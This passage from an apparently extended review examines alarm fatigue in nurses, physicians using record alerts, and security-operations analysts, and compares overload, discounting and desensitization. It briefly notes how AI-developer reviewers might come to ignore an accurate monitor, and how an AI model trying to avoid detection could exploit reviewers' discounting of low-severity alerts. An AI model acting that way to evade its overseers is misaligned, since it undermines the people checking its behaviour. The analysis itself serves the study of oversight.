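| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

Bonafide and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to these times. In intensive care, the estimated typical response time rose from 2.8 minutes in the lowest group to 8.5 minutes in the highest. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 minutes to 15.6.

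The ward's raw response times are less regular than the model's estimates. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses' median response time was slightly shorter than after a quiet spell, but a quarter of the new alarms went unanswered for almost an hour. That looks more like a few long absences than a general slowing. The group contains only 58 alarms, so one or two filming sessions could have produced the pattern.

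The sample was also too small to adjust for other differences between nurses or patients. A nurse might have been slow because another patient needed help, or because this child was stable and kept kicking off a sensor. The delay could also have caused some of the alarms, since a loose sensor keeps alarming until someone reattaches it. The text messages on the nurses' phones gave only a room number and the word "monitor". It would have been sensible for a nurse to discount alarms based on the child's recent history, because that was one of the few clues to whether a new alarm mattered.

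#### The larger study

The group then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours on a single ward, capturing 11,745 alarms. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, describe the methods, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises the results. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The median was 10.4 minutes after adjustment, but it varied a great deal with the circumstances:

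| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has several patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child has complex medical needs | 5.3 | Child has routine problems | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
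| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Response time also rose 15% with each hour of the nurse's shift. Over six hours, that more than doubles it.

Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses responded to those in under a minute on average, according to the hospital's own summary, Children’s Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

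#### Why the results differ

The monitors produced about 21 alarms an hour in the larger study and 24 in the earlier one, so a shortage of alarms doesn't explain why the link disappeared. But the earlier team had first approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter for alarms, and had included intensive care, where responses slowed most. The larger study included any monitored child on the ward who was staying long enough to film and had a parent there to consent. It may therefore have contained fewer extreme cases, and it didn't test the intensive-care result.

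The larger study also observed many of its 38 nurses more than once, over 100 sessions in total, so the researchers could see whether the same nurse behaved differently under different conditions. In the earlier study, most nurses appeared only once. If a slow nurse happened to have a child with many alarms, the researchers could not tell whether the nurse or the number of alarms caused the delay. The larger study also adjusted for staffing, experience, the kind of alarm and the other factors in the table at the same time.

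The two studies also defined a response differently. The larger one counted any clinician looking at the central display at the nurses' station, while the earlier one required somebody to enter the room or look into it. A nurse who glanced at the display, saw that the child was fine and kept working would have counted as responding only in the larger study. Nurses are probably most tempted to do this with the children whose monitors alarm most, so some of the slowing in the earlier study may have been nurses checking from a distance.

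For ordinary wards, then, the larger study is better evidence.

#### What the larger study implies about the cause

Most of the differences in the table fit discounting. Nurses came sooner when an alarm was more likely to matter, because of its type, the child's condition or an earlier alarm that had turned out to be real. Bonafide's group similarly suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life. A family member in the room may slow the response because the nurse expects to hear from them if something is wrong.

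Discounting can also explain why alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. If nurses have learned over months that more than 99 in 100 alarms on the ward need no action, they learn very little from 40 more.

The nurses in Philadelphia seem to have considered how serious an alarm was as well as how likely it was to be true. They responded fastest to alarms for dangerous heart rhythms, even though Drew and colleagues found that these alarms are often false. The students in Bliss and colleagues' experiment mostly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, but a nurse who did the same would ignore most alarms for a stopped heart.

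The rise over the shift suggests tiredness, which, unlike desensitization, should go away after a night's sleep. It could also reflect discounting, if nurses spend the first hours of a shift learning which of their patients set off alarms for no reason. Overload probably matters too, since nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as those with several.

Desensitized clinicians would respond weakly even to real emergencies, so the quick responses to actionable alarms are evidence against desensitization. But the researchers' definition of "actionable" may have made those responses look quicker than they were. Reviewers classed an alarm as actionable mainly when they saw a clinician treat the child or consult a colleague. Suppose a child's oxygen drops for two minutes and then recovers. If a nurse arrives after one minute and gives oxygen, the alarm is actionable. If the nurse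 arrives after ten minutes, there is nothing left to treat, and the reviewers might call the same alarm non-actionable. They tried to prevent this by including alarms that nobody witnessed but that should have led to treatment, such as those for a prolonged drop in oxygen, but they still had to decide which drops were long enough to count.

Nurses with a year or more on the job took twice as long to respond as newer nurses, which is the result that best fits desensitization. MacMurchy and colleagues describe the two-hour count of alarms as a proxy for "acute" alarm fatigue, so it wouldn't detect a change that builds up over years. However, experienced nurses may be better at telling which alarms can wait, and newer ones may go to the room because they aren't sure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether experienced nurses are also slower to reach children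 who need them, and 50 actionable alarms are too few for that.

### Newborn and emergency care

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) studied a Dutch newborn intensive-care unit where every baby had a private room. A camera on top of the patient monitor took a picture of the door every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours, ten babies set off 5,967 alarms of the most urgent kind. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

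Most alarms stopped before anyone could have reached the patient, so this is less worrying than it sounds, even for such fragile patients. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, and three quarters 22 seconds or less. Nurses who came within the 90 seconds typically took 55 seconds. Short alarms are common elsewhere too. In a newborn unit in Kenya, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.

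The Dutch nurses were more likely to respond to some types of alarm than others. Joshi and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of answered alarms divided by the number of unanswered ones. Compared with a low-oxygen alarm, the odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat and 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm. For example, if nurses answered 26% of low-oxygen alarms, they would answer 34% of slow-heartbeat alarms and 11% of ventilator alarms. The odds rose by 15% for each additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted.

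Nurses also came sooner for unstable babies than for chronically ill ones. The baby with the most alarms, 1,573, had a chronic lung disease, and its odds of getting a response were far lower than a typical baby's. But the baby with the second most, 1,284, was more likely than average to get a response. With only ten babies, this is little more than an anecdote, but it suggests that the number of alarms alone doesn't determine how nurses respond.

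In a questionnaire of 56 nurses in the same unit, most considered the urgent alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room when one sounded. The others first looked at their handheld devices and considered what they knew about the baby. The nurses therefore knew they were leaving many alarms unanswered and still took them seriously, which does not fit desensitization.

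In emergency departments, more alarms seem to slow staff down slightly. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm after 11 seconds and a low-severity one after 132. The two busier hospitals usually had about 120 alarms an hour, and an additional 128 an hour added one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five additional alarms an hour added a second.

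Doubling the load would thus delay confirmation of a high-severity alarm by about 9% and, if the trend is a straight line, of a low-severity one by about 20%. The staff seem to have put off the less urgent alarms when they were busy, as one would hope. The log shows when staff confirmed an alarm, but not whether anyone went to the patient.

### Alerts in electronic patient records

Doctors also receive alerts from the software in which they keep patients' records. Ancker and colleagues found that the acceptance rate fell 30% with each additional reminder per visit. This need not mean a steep loss of attention, because clinicians may have acted on almost as many reminders as before. A typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 19% of them, or 0.62 per visit. With one more reminder and an acceptance rate 30% lower, the clinician would accept 0.57 per visit. Overload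 would have this effect if clinicians only had time for a limited number of additional tasks per visit, but so would a fixed number of worthwhile reminders per visit, with the rest being clutter.

Ancker's group also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, which contradicts the simple theory that overload makes clinicians accept fewer. The researchers suspect that this has to do with patients who take many drugs, but they didn't measure how many drugs patients took.

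When the same reminder came up again for the same patient, clinicians who had dismissed it the first time dismissed 88% of the repeats, while those who had accepted it dismissed 52%. This suggests that many were sticking to a decision about a particular patient, but the difference could also arise because some clinicians accept far more reminders than others. Fatigue of any kind is hard to detect in the responses to drug alerts, because the typical clinician accepted practically none of them.

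#### A decline over 36 weeks

Ancker's group saw no general decline in response to six newly introduced reminders. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did see one. They followed 178 physicians who received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate started at about 50%, fell by 2.7% in each two-week period and then levelled off at about 35%, according to Health Data Management's *Study*. (Ancker's group give the decline as 2.7% a week, but at that pace the rate would have fallen below 20% by week 36.)

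Referrals to the trial fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%. If both figures are shares of all alerts, physicians initially referred two thirds of the patients whose alerts they responded to, and by the end only about a quarter. They were still responding to many alerts but increasingly answering no. They may have already referred the suitable patients, or decided that the trial wasn't right for the people they treated. Someone who has stopped noticing an alert wouldn't open it and decline. The same cause could explain the fall in responses, which would then be discounting, because a physician who expects to say no has little reason to open the next alert.

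The studies may disagree partly because the alerts had different purposes. A reminder to test a diabetic patient's blood is as useful in its eighth month as in its first, but a request for trial participants becomes less useful as suitable patients run out. The starting points also differed. Ancker's clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. In such a system, the response to a new reminder may be so poor from the first day that it can't fall much further. Ancker's group acknowledge this possibility.

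They also had usable data from only 46 clinicians, and they looked only for an early peak followed by a decline. Acceptance of two of the six reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell. They didn't count this as desensitization, but it could be if clinicians take a few months to get used to a new reminder before they tire of it.

#### The effect of other alerts

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) followed a single alert for much longer, about three and a half years, across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and it didn't interrupt the physician's work. For more than a year at first, physicians used it in 50% to 60% of visits. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Use of the depression alert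 then declined gradually over many months.

Murad's group compared visits by how many alerts of any kind the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjustment, physicians responded to the depression alert in 39% of visits in the lowest quarter (fewer than 125 alerts), 42% in the next, 32% in the third and 20% in the highest (more than 720). The response rate varied much less with the number of other alerts in the same visit, falling from 35% with none to 30% with three or more.

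Overload should be worst when several alerts compete in the same visit, so the stronger effect of alerts from the past 90 days is better evidence of discounting. The depression alert hadn't become less accurate, but physicians may have learned that alerts in general weren't worth reading and discounted this one too. If reviewers at AI developers behave in the same way, they could start to ignore an accurate monitor because less accurate ones share its queue.

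The physicians still distinguished between mild and serious cases. The odds of a response rose by about 5% for each additional point on the depression questionnaire, so a patient who scored 20 had about 60% higher odds than one who scored 10. Physicians could also ignore the alert while treating the illness. Psychiatrists responded in only 8% of visits, presumably because they were already treating the patient's depression.

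These results may help explain why the two earlier studies disagreed. Among the physicians who had seen the most alerts, further alerts in the same visit did not change their response, perhaps because it was already so low. Ancker's clinicians, who received thousands of reminders a year, may have been in a similar position, while the response rate of Embi and Leonard's physicians could still drop.

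A weakness of the 90-day result, however, is that Murad and colleagues adjusted for many features of the doctors and patients but not for the date. Physicians' 90-day totals rose after June 2019, so the effect of anything else that changed around then could look like an effect of the totals. The depression alert was also getting older, and a test of desensitization would need to separate the effect of its age from the effect of the number of other alerts. A major software upgrade and the Covid-19 shutdown came after the decline had begun, but they could have added to it.

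### The limits of observation without random assignment

Researchers can count alarms from logs and measure response times from video without random assignment. In video recordings from one ward, nurses took about a minute to answer some alarms and more than ten minutes to answer others, so whatever the cause, they hadn't become unresponsive to alarms in general.

Video and log studies can't easily show why nurses respond slowly, because hospitals don't assign patients to nurses at random. A child who might deteriorate is more likely to get a nurse with no other patients, so a faster response could come from the lighter workload or from the nurse's concern about that child. Statistical adjustment only helps with what the researchers recorded, and cameras don't record how worried a nurse was at the start of the shift. To isolate the effect of the number of alarms, researchers would have to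 vary it themselves, for example by randomly choosing which wards get wider alarm limits. Some alarm-reduction programmes deliberately vary the number of alarms, though not always at random.

Embi and Leonard's study was part of a trial that randomised which physicians received the alerts, but not how long each had been receiving them when a given patient came in. The decline over time is therefore observational, and a shrinking supply of suitable patients over the same weeks could have contributed to it.

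Being filmed may also have changed how nurses responded. Four of the 36 nurses in Bonafide's earlier study said they had responded faster because of the cameras. Both of his studies required a parent to be present to give consent, and nurses responded more slowly when family members were in the room, so the filmed children may have waited longer than others on the ward.

Desensitization is especially hard to observe in video and log studies. All the clinicians had been exposed to alarms for months or years before the recording began, so the studies had no unexposed group for comparison. Among these studies, only the Dutch questionnaire measured how serious clinicians thought an alarm was.

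The most useful study would compare how fast nurses with different amounts of alarm exposure reach patients who really need help, but such patients are rare. Bonafide's group captured 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours of video, and the three main members of the team spent about 3,370 hours on the project. Collecting 400 actionable alarms on the same ward would take about 4,400 hours of video and 27,000 hours of work, or roughly 15 years for one full-time person.

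## Surveys and interviews with nurses and security analysts

Cameras show when a nurse reaches a patient but not what the nurse thought of the alarm, so researchers have given nurses questionnaires and interviewed both nurses and security analysts. The answers are better evidence of how people feel about alarms than of how they respond to them.

### What an alarm-fatigue questionnaire asks

Staff at the Charité hospital in Berlin developed a short questionnaire for nurses and doctors in intensive care. In *A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians*, Wunderlich, Amende-Wolf and colleagues (2023) started with 124 possible questions and cut them to 27 with the help of staff interviews and 32 experts. They then analysed 585 sets of answers and kept nine statements, which people rate from 0 ("I do not agree at all") to 4 ("I very much agree").

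Five of the statements form an "alarm stress" scale. They cover whether too many alarms lower the person's motivation and performance, cause symptoms such as headaches or bad sleep, reduce concentration, interrupt work and cause confusion. The other four form an "alarm coping" scale, which is mostly about the ward. They cover whether everyone receives regularly updated alarm instructions, whether the responsible staff respond quickly and appropriately, whether the signals make clear which patient needs help and how urgently, and whether staff adjust alarm limits to each patient. Agreeing with these four lowers the score. The total runs from 0 to 36, and a higher score means more alarm fatigue.

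None of the nine statements is about whether the respondent now answers alarms more slowly or takes them less seriously. Wunderlich and colleagues expected one group of questions to capture desensitization, but the answers did not form such a group. They also dropped a question about false alarms, partly because false alarms are so common in intensive care that they thought it added little. The questionnaire therefore measures stress and how well a ward manages its alarms, which provides some evidence about overload but very little about discounting or desensitization.

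A nurse who has become indifferent to alarms could even get a lower alarm stress score than before. A nurse who used to get headaches from alarms but now hardly notices them would report less stress, although the risk of missing a real emergency may have gone up.

### What nurses report

For *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues gave the Charité questionnaire to 70 nurses at a university hospital in Munich. The 59 who rated all nine statements averaged 17.7 points, with scores from 5 to 28. That average is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. The researchers call it moderate to high alarm fatigue, but no research yet ties a particular score to a rate of missed alarms.

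The statement about regularly updated instructions added the most to the average score, 2.9 points out of a possible 4. Only 11% of the nurses said they received them. The hospital could therefore lower its nurses' alarm-fatigue scores by sending them updated instructions every few months, even if nobody responded to alarms differently.

Scores didn't differ significantly by experience or by the number of days worked, but one group in each comparison was very small. The 52 nurses with more than a year in intensive care averaged 18.1 points, and the six with less averaged 15.0. With so few newcomers, the true average for experienced nurses could plausibly be anywhere from almost 2 points lower than for newcomers to about 8 points higher. Only nine nurses worked eight days a month or fewer. These results don't rule out that fatigue builds up with exposure.

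A Polish survey, *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023), is more informative about experience because it included 400 nurses. It used an older questionnaire by Torabizadeh and colleagues, which asks more directly about behaviour. The average score was 25.8 on a scale from 8 to 44. About 23% of the nurses said they usually or always became indifferent when alarms went off repeatedly, 40% became impatient, and 34% couldn't concentrate on their work because of the sounds. Almost 10% turned alarms down at the start of each shift.

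Nurses who had been in the job longer didn't score higher (the correlation was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The sample was large enough that the survey would probably have detected a correlation of even 0.15. This is some evidence that alarm fatigue doesn't build up gradually over a career, although the nurses whom alarms bothered most may have left. Among the nurses filmed in Philadelphia, however, the experienced ones took twice as long to respond as the newer ones. If Polish nurses behave similarly, this questionnaire doesn't measure whatever slows them down.

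Nurses who had taken training on their ward's monitors scored lower, and those on 12-hour shifts scored higher. But the factors in the statistical model together explained at most 6% of the variation in scores. Training may not have caused the lower scores, since hospitals that train their staff may also set their alarms better.

Surveys differ widely in how many nurses admit to indifference. In a survey by Carelli and colleagues, most nurses said they felt indifferent when alarms occurred repeatedly. In *Alarm fatigue and perceived stress among critical care nurses*, a survey of 187 Palestinian nurses, the same statement received the lowest rating of any in the survey, 0.80 out of 4.

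*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed that survey and 12 other articles, including studies regardless of their quality. Nurses in these articles reported headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and less patience. In one study, 75% said alarms made them more physically exhausted, and 87% said alarms interfered with their work. Some studies linked alarm fatigue to burnout, but either could contribute to the other, since exhausted nurses may find alarms harder to bear.

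The review is less reliable on behaviour. Bråberg and colleagues write that 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In the earlier review they cite for this figure, Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues' *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), 93% of nurses said only that alarm fatigue may have this effect, not that it had.

### Whether scores predict responses

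No study appears to have compared individual nurses' questionnaire scores with how quickly they answered real alarms. In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire*, Wunderlich, Krampe and colleagues (2024) tested the questionnaire on two more groups, of 265 and 1,212 staff, and compared the scores with people's own estimates of their alarm fatigue, from 0% to 100%. The correlations were 0.45 and 0.53, so the questionnaire roughly matches what people believe about themselves. Wunderlich and colleagues concede that the assumption that people can judge their own alarm fatigue accurately is "likely flawed", since otherwise nobody would need a questionnaire.

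Newer studies mostly compare questionnaires with other questionnaires. *Cross‐Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Japanese Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire (CAFQa)* compared its questionnaire with measures of job stress and insomnia. *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors*, a study in Malawi, found a correlation of 0.96 between alarm fatigue and a score for alarm-related behaviour. Separate measures of how people feel and what they do rarely agree so closely, so the two scores probably measure some of the same things.

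Joshi and colleagues came closest to properly checking survey answers against behavior, because they both surveyed the nurses in the Dutch newborn unit and filmed the doors of the patients' rooms. The nurses didn't feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, but when an urgent alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only about a quarter of the time. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the nurses who reported more fatigue also responded more slowly.

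### False alarms and benign triggers

Self-reports from security analysts have a different problem, because analysts don't all mean the same thing by "false positive". Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022), then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Five of the SOCs monitored other organisations' networks for a fee, and two monitored their own organisation's. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

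The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives. When the interviewers asked what counted as a false positive, analysts distinguished false alarms from what one of them called benign triggers. A false alarm goes off when nothing relevant to security has happened. A benign trigger is a correct alert that requires no action because there is a legitimate reason for what the detection rule found. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, a common software platform with known security holes, will keep going off at a company that knowingly runs old versions because its other programs need them.

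The line between the two isn't always clear. One customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert for an attempted attack. The rule matched the right words, but no attack had taken place, so the alert could go in either category. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

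Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers, but they base this on analysts' impressions, not a count, so the proportion is uncertain. The distinction between benign triggers and false positives may explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) didn't consider false positives a major problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives can be satisfied with a tool's accuracy and still spend most of the day closing its alerts.

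A more precise rule can prevent false alarms, but to prevent benign triggers, someone has to tell the software what is normal for a particular organisation. Each such exception is risky because an attacker may later do the same thing.

### How analysts decide

Analysts need to know what a machine is for, who owns it and what has recently changed before they can tell a benign trigger from an attack. At one centre they investigated a flood of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Others looked into large data transfers between two companies before learning that one had just bought the other. Another analyst had learned to check customers' working days, because a network that goes quiet on a Friday may be in a country where Friday is a day off.

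Analysts who work for outside providers often lack this knowledge, because customers decide what to share. They also have reasons to escalate too much. One engineer said most analysts were afraid not to report an alert to the customer, and other interviewees mentioned fines. These pressures should make analysts escalate on weaker evidence. Customers' complaints about unnecessary reports have the opposite effect, and interviews can't show which effect is stronger.

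The analysts placed much more trust in alerts from rules they had written themselves for a particular network, and in alerts that combined evidence from several tools, than in other alerts. They had little trust in commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and no reason. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the effect of unexplained alerts as desensitization, but it looks more like discounting, because the analysts had lost trust in particular sources and still took alerts from sources they trusted seriously.

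These accounts of how analysts decide may be incomplete. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases from their own SOC and about five minutes for each. The analysts made 60 of the 72 classifications correctly (83%) but properly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case involving harmless traffic from software developers, 11 of the 12 analysts were right, but only one could explain why.

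An 83% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six cases were harmless and someone who called everything harmless would have scored 67%. In the two cases of real malicious activity, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24.

Some of the poor explanations may be due to the time limit and the researchers' strict standards for what counted as an explanation. But analysts who were more confident or more experienced did not give better ones. Analysts also complained of missing information, though nearly all of it was available in the logs or the database of the organisation's machines. If people misjudge what held them back half an hour earlier, their accounts of why they ignore alerts in general deserve some caution.

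### Alert volumes and coping behaviours

Among Alahmadi and colleagues' survey respondents, 45% said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Some at large companies reported more than 100,000 a day, with fewer than 20 analysts to handle them. Software first combines related alerts, so far fewer cases reach a person. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of hundreds to thousands of alerts per shift at large companies.

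Good figures for the share of alerts that nobody examines are harder to find. Industry reports describe growing backlogs, but many come from companies that sell tools for handling alerts and benefit if the problem looks large. Ndichu and colleagues cite several industry reports on alert volumes and backlogs but don't repeat their numbers. The finding that about 0.01% of alerts were linked to real attacks is more trustworthy because researchers measured it in a working SOC, though only one. At that rate, a centre with 5,000 alerts a day would see one linked to an attack about every two days.

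An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can handle 96 in eight hours, so 20 analysts can handle 1,920. If they received 5,000 alerts a day, more than 60% would go unread. Neither better training nor more vigilance would fix this overload.

According to Ndichu and colleagues, some analysts cope by writing blanket suppression rules, which hide every alert of a certain kind. Others read only the alerts that the software rates as serious, or rely too much on its ratings in general. Ndichu and colleagues cite interviews by Alahmadi's group for this, but those interviews don't describe blanket suppression. In the accompanying survey, 47% said they used severity ratings to process alerts, which could just mean that they started with the most severe. It is therefore unclear how common the riskier shortcuts are. Alahmadi and colleagues also recruited participants through senior managers,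 which may have discouraged analysts from admitting that they skip alerts.

Blanket suppression is an extreme form of discounting. An analyst who distrusts a kind of alert may still notice an unusual one, but nobody will see it if a rule hides every alert of that kind.

### How the two jobs differ

| | Intensive-care nurses | Security analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | About one audible alarm every four minutes for a nurse with two patients | Often thousands of alerts a day for a team, before software combines them |
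| Time per case | Seconds to check a screen, longer to go to the patient | Several minutes of looking things up |
| Feedback on errors | Often within minutes, if the nurse checks the patient | Quick for unnecessary escalations; slow or absent for missed attacks |
| Opponent | None | Attackers who can exploit what analysts ignore |

The nurses' alarm rate comes from the San Francisco logs, which are a better guide than the estimates in surveys and reviews. Those often repeat a higher figure of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift. The Polish study quotes that range but also gives an average of 142 per patient per day in general intensive care, and Bråberg and colleagues give the same range per day, not per shift.

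An analyst needs minutes to check each doubtful alert, so a backlog can build up and persist. Most of a nurse's alarms stop by themselves or when someone responds. Overload should therefore lead to late responses on a busy ward and unread alerts in a SOC.

Feedback matters most for discounting. A nurse who goes to the bedside learns at once whether the alarm needed a response, and over time can learn which alarms to trust. An analyst who never finds out about missed attacks could go on believing that a whole category of alert is harmless.

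Discounting alarms is more dangerous for analysts than for nurses because an intruder can exploit the habit. An intruder who knows that analysts skip low-severity alerts can try to avoid triggering anything more severe. In Moosmann and colleagues' exercise, all 12 analysts correctly dismissed alerts from the organisation's own vulnerability scanner, a program that probes machines for weaknesses. An intruder who took control of that scanner could cause similar alerts. A record of harmless alerts in one category is therefore weaker evidence of safety in a SOC than on a ward. The same would apply to people reviewing an AI model that was trying to avoid detection.

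### What people can't report about themselves

Overload is fairly easy to report because people usually know when they have too much to do. In interviews for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, some nurses said frequent alarms overloaded them mentally and made them less responsive. People can often report that they discount alarms too, as the analysts did when they named the tools they didn't trust.

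Desensitization is harder to report because it changes the standard people use to judge themselves. If a serious event no longer seems serious to someone, they have no reason to think their reaction is too weak. Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some staff may not notice how alarms affect their work. Surveys may therefore show plenty of overload and discounting but little desensitization, even where all three are present.

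Survey results also depend on who responds. Wunderlich and colleagues suspect that staff who suffered more from alarms were more likely to take part, and that some exaggerated to get changes made. Both would raise the average score. Nurses who had stopped noticing alarms would also have little reason to volunteer.

Memory is also unreliable for alarms that people didn't notice, so surveys can't reliably measure how many they missed. After one patient died, American investigators took nurses' inability to recall hearing the low-heart-rate alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue, according to the 2020 review.

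## Deaths and data breaches in which an alarm had sounded

The patient whose nurses couldn't recall the alarms was an 89-year-old man who died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in January 2010. His death is probably the best-known case of alarm fatigue. Well-known cases in computer security include the 2013 theft of card numbers from the retailer Target. But in several of these hospital and security cases, someone had switched the alarm off, nobody could hear it, or staff looked at it and decided to wait.

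### A death at Massachusetts General Hospital

In *Did you hear an alarm?*, Bryan, Hopkins and Holden (2012) describe the death of a man who came to their hospital for abdominal surgery. His heart's electrical signals failed during the operation, and doctors gave him a temporary pacing wire. He recovered well enough for staff to remove the wire and move him to a surgical ward, where a bedside monitor tracked his heart. On the fourth day after surgery, the day before he was due to get a permanent pacemaker, he walked in the hall and saw his family. Within an hour of the visit, staff found him without a pulse and could not revive him.

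The monitor had three levels of heart-rhythm alarm. A crisis, such as a stopped heart, set off three loud, high beeps. A warning, such as a slow heartbeat, set off two lower beeps, and the mildest level set off a single tone. Someone had switched off this patient's crisis alarm at the central station and silenced his bedside monitor. The hospital never found out who switched off the crisis alarm, or when. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient's death brings focus to recurring problems with critical alarms*, the chief nurse suggested that staff might have switched it off during another patient's emergency, believing they had only paused it.

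A patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died after his heart rate fell for about 20 minutes and his heart stopped. A two-beep warning had sounded at the central station, first for low blood oxygen and then for a slow heartbeat. Ten nurses on duty couldn't recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on three hallway signs, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010). The hospital later paid the family $850,000, according to CBS News' *Mass. General Settles 'Alarm Fatigue' Death Lawsuit*.

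Nurses told state investigators that hearing alarms all day had desensitized them. They apparently meant that they no longer noticed the sounds, not that they knew a patient's heart was slowing and thought little of it. "Overload" describes this better than "desensitization", although the published accounts don't include how many alarms sounded that morning or how busy the nurses were.

The case is also consistent with discounting. The slow-heartbeat warning sounded exactly like the oxygen warning before it, so staff could easily have mistaken it for another oxygen warning. Staff also wrongly believed that the monitor would always sound a crisis alarm for a deadly rhythm, which gave them good reason to think that two beeps could wait.

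The silent crisis alarm was a separate failure, because nurses can't respond to an alarm that doesn't sound. Bryan and colleagues list several causes: the monitoring system was only eight months old, staff didn't know that anyone could turn the crisis alarm off, and nobody recognised the on-screen message that it was off.

Engineers at the hospital removed the off option and checked more than 1,100 monitoring devices. The hospital also assigned nurses to watch the central monitors, which suggests that nobody had clearly been responsible for them before. Its training slogan, "Every Alarm Warrants Action", is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Philadelphia, where about 1% of alarms on a ward were actionable. Staff who tried to follow the slogan would soon be overloaded.

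A death seven months later at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester, Massachusetts, is a clearer example of alarm fatigue because the alarms worked. A 60-year-old man was in intensive care after a tree branch fell on his head. Alarms for a fast heart rate and falling blood oxygen went unanswered for about an hour. Staff came when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing, but by then he had irreversible brain damage. *Alarm Fatigue* (Lopes, 2014) reports that the hospital's inquiry found nurses felt overwhelmed by the alarms and by the number of patients on monitors, some of whom had no medical need for one. That finding supports overload as an explanation. The response to the critical alarm also suggests that staff were discounting the less urgent ones, and it counts against a general loss of concern.

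### Silent and switched-off alarms

Kowalczyk's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* (Boston Globe, 2011) describes these two deaths and nine others. In eight of the nine, a loose lead, a dead battery or another fault kept the monitor from sounding the critical alarm. In the ninth, nurses mixed up two patients' monitors and treated the wrong man.

Most of the faulty monitors signaled a problem, but often with a milder sound than a crisis alarm. At one hospital, a battery warning sounded for about 75 minutes before the battery died. At another, a lead had fallen off a patient's chest, but the monitor's volume was low and staff were in a meeting. Nurses probably learn to discount such signals because a loose lead is usually harmless. But a monitor with a loose lead can't detect a stopped heart, so the signal is more urgent than it sounds.

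Monitors can also be difficult to set correctly. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive-care nurses to do 40 common tasks on a type of monitor their units already used. Only two of the tasks were completed by all 30 nurses. Half failed to change a lower limit for blood pressure, and five failed to make the alarm louder. Paying more attention to alarms wouldn't prevent a death caused by such a mistake.

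### How many deaths

National counts of alarm-related deaths cover different periods and devices:

| Source of the count | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of alarm-related deaths | 2005–2008, or January 2005 to June 2010 | 566 |
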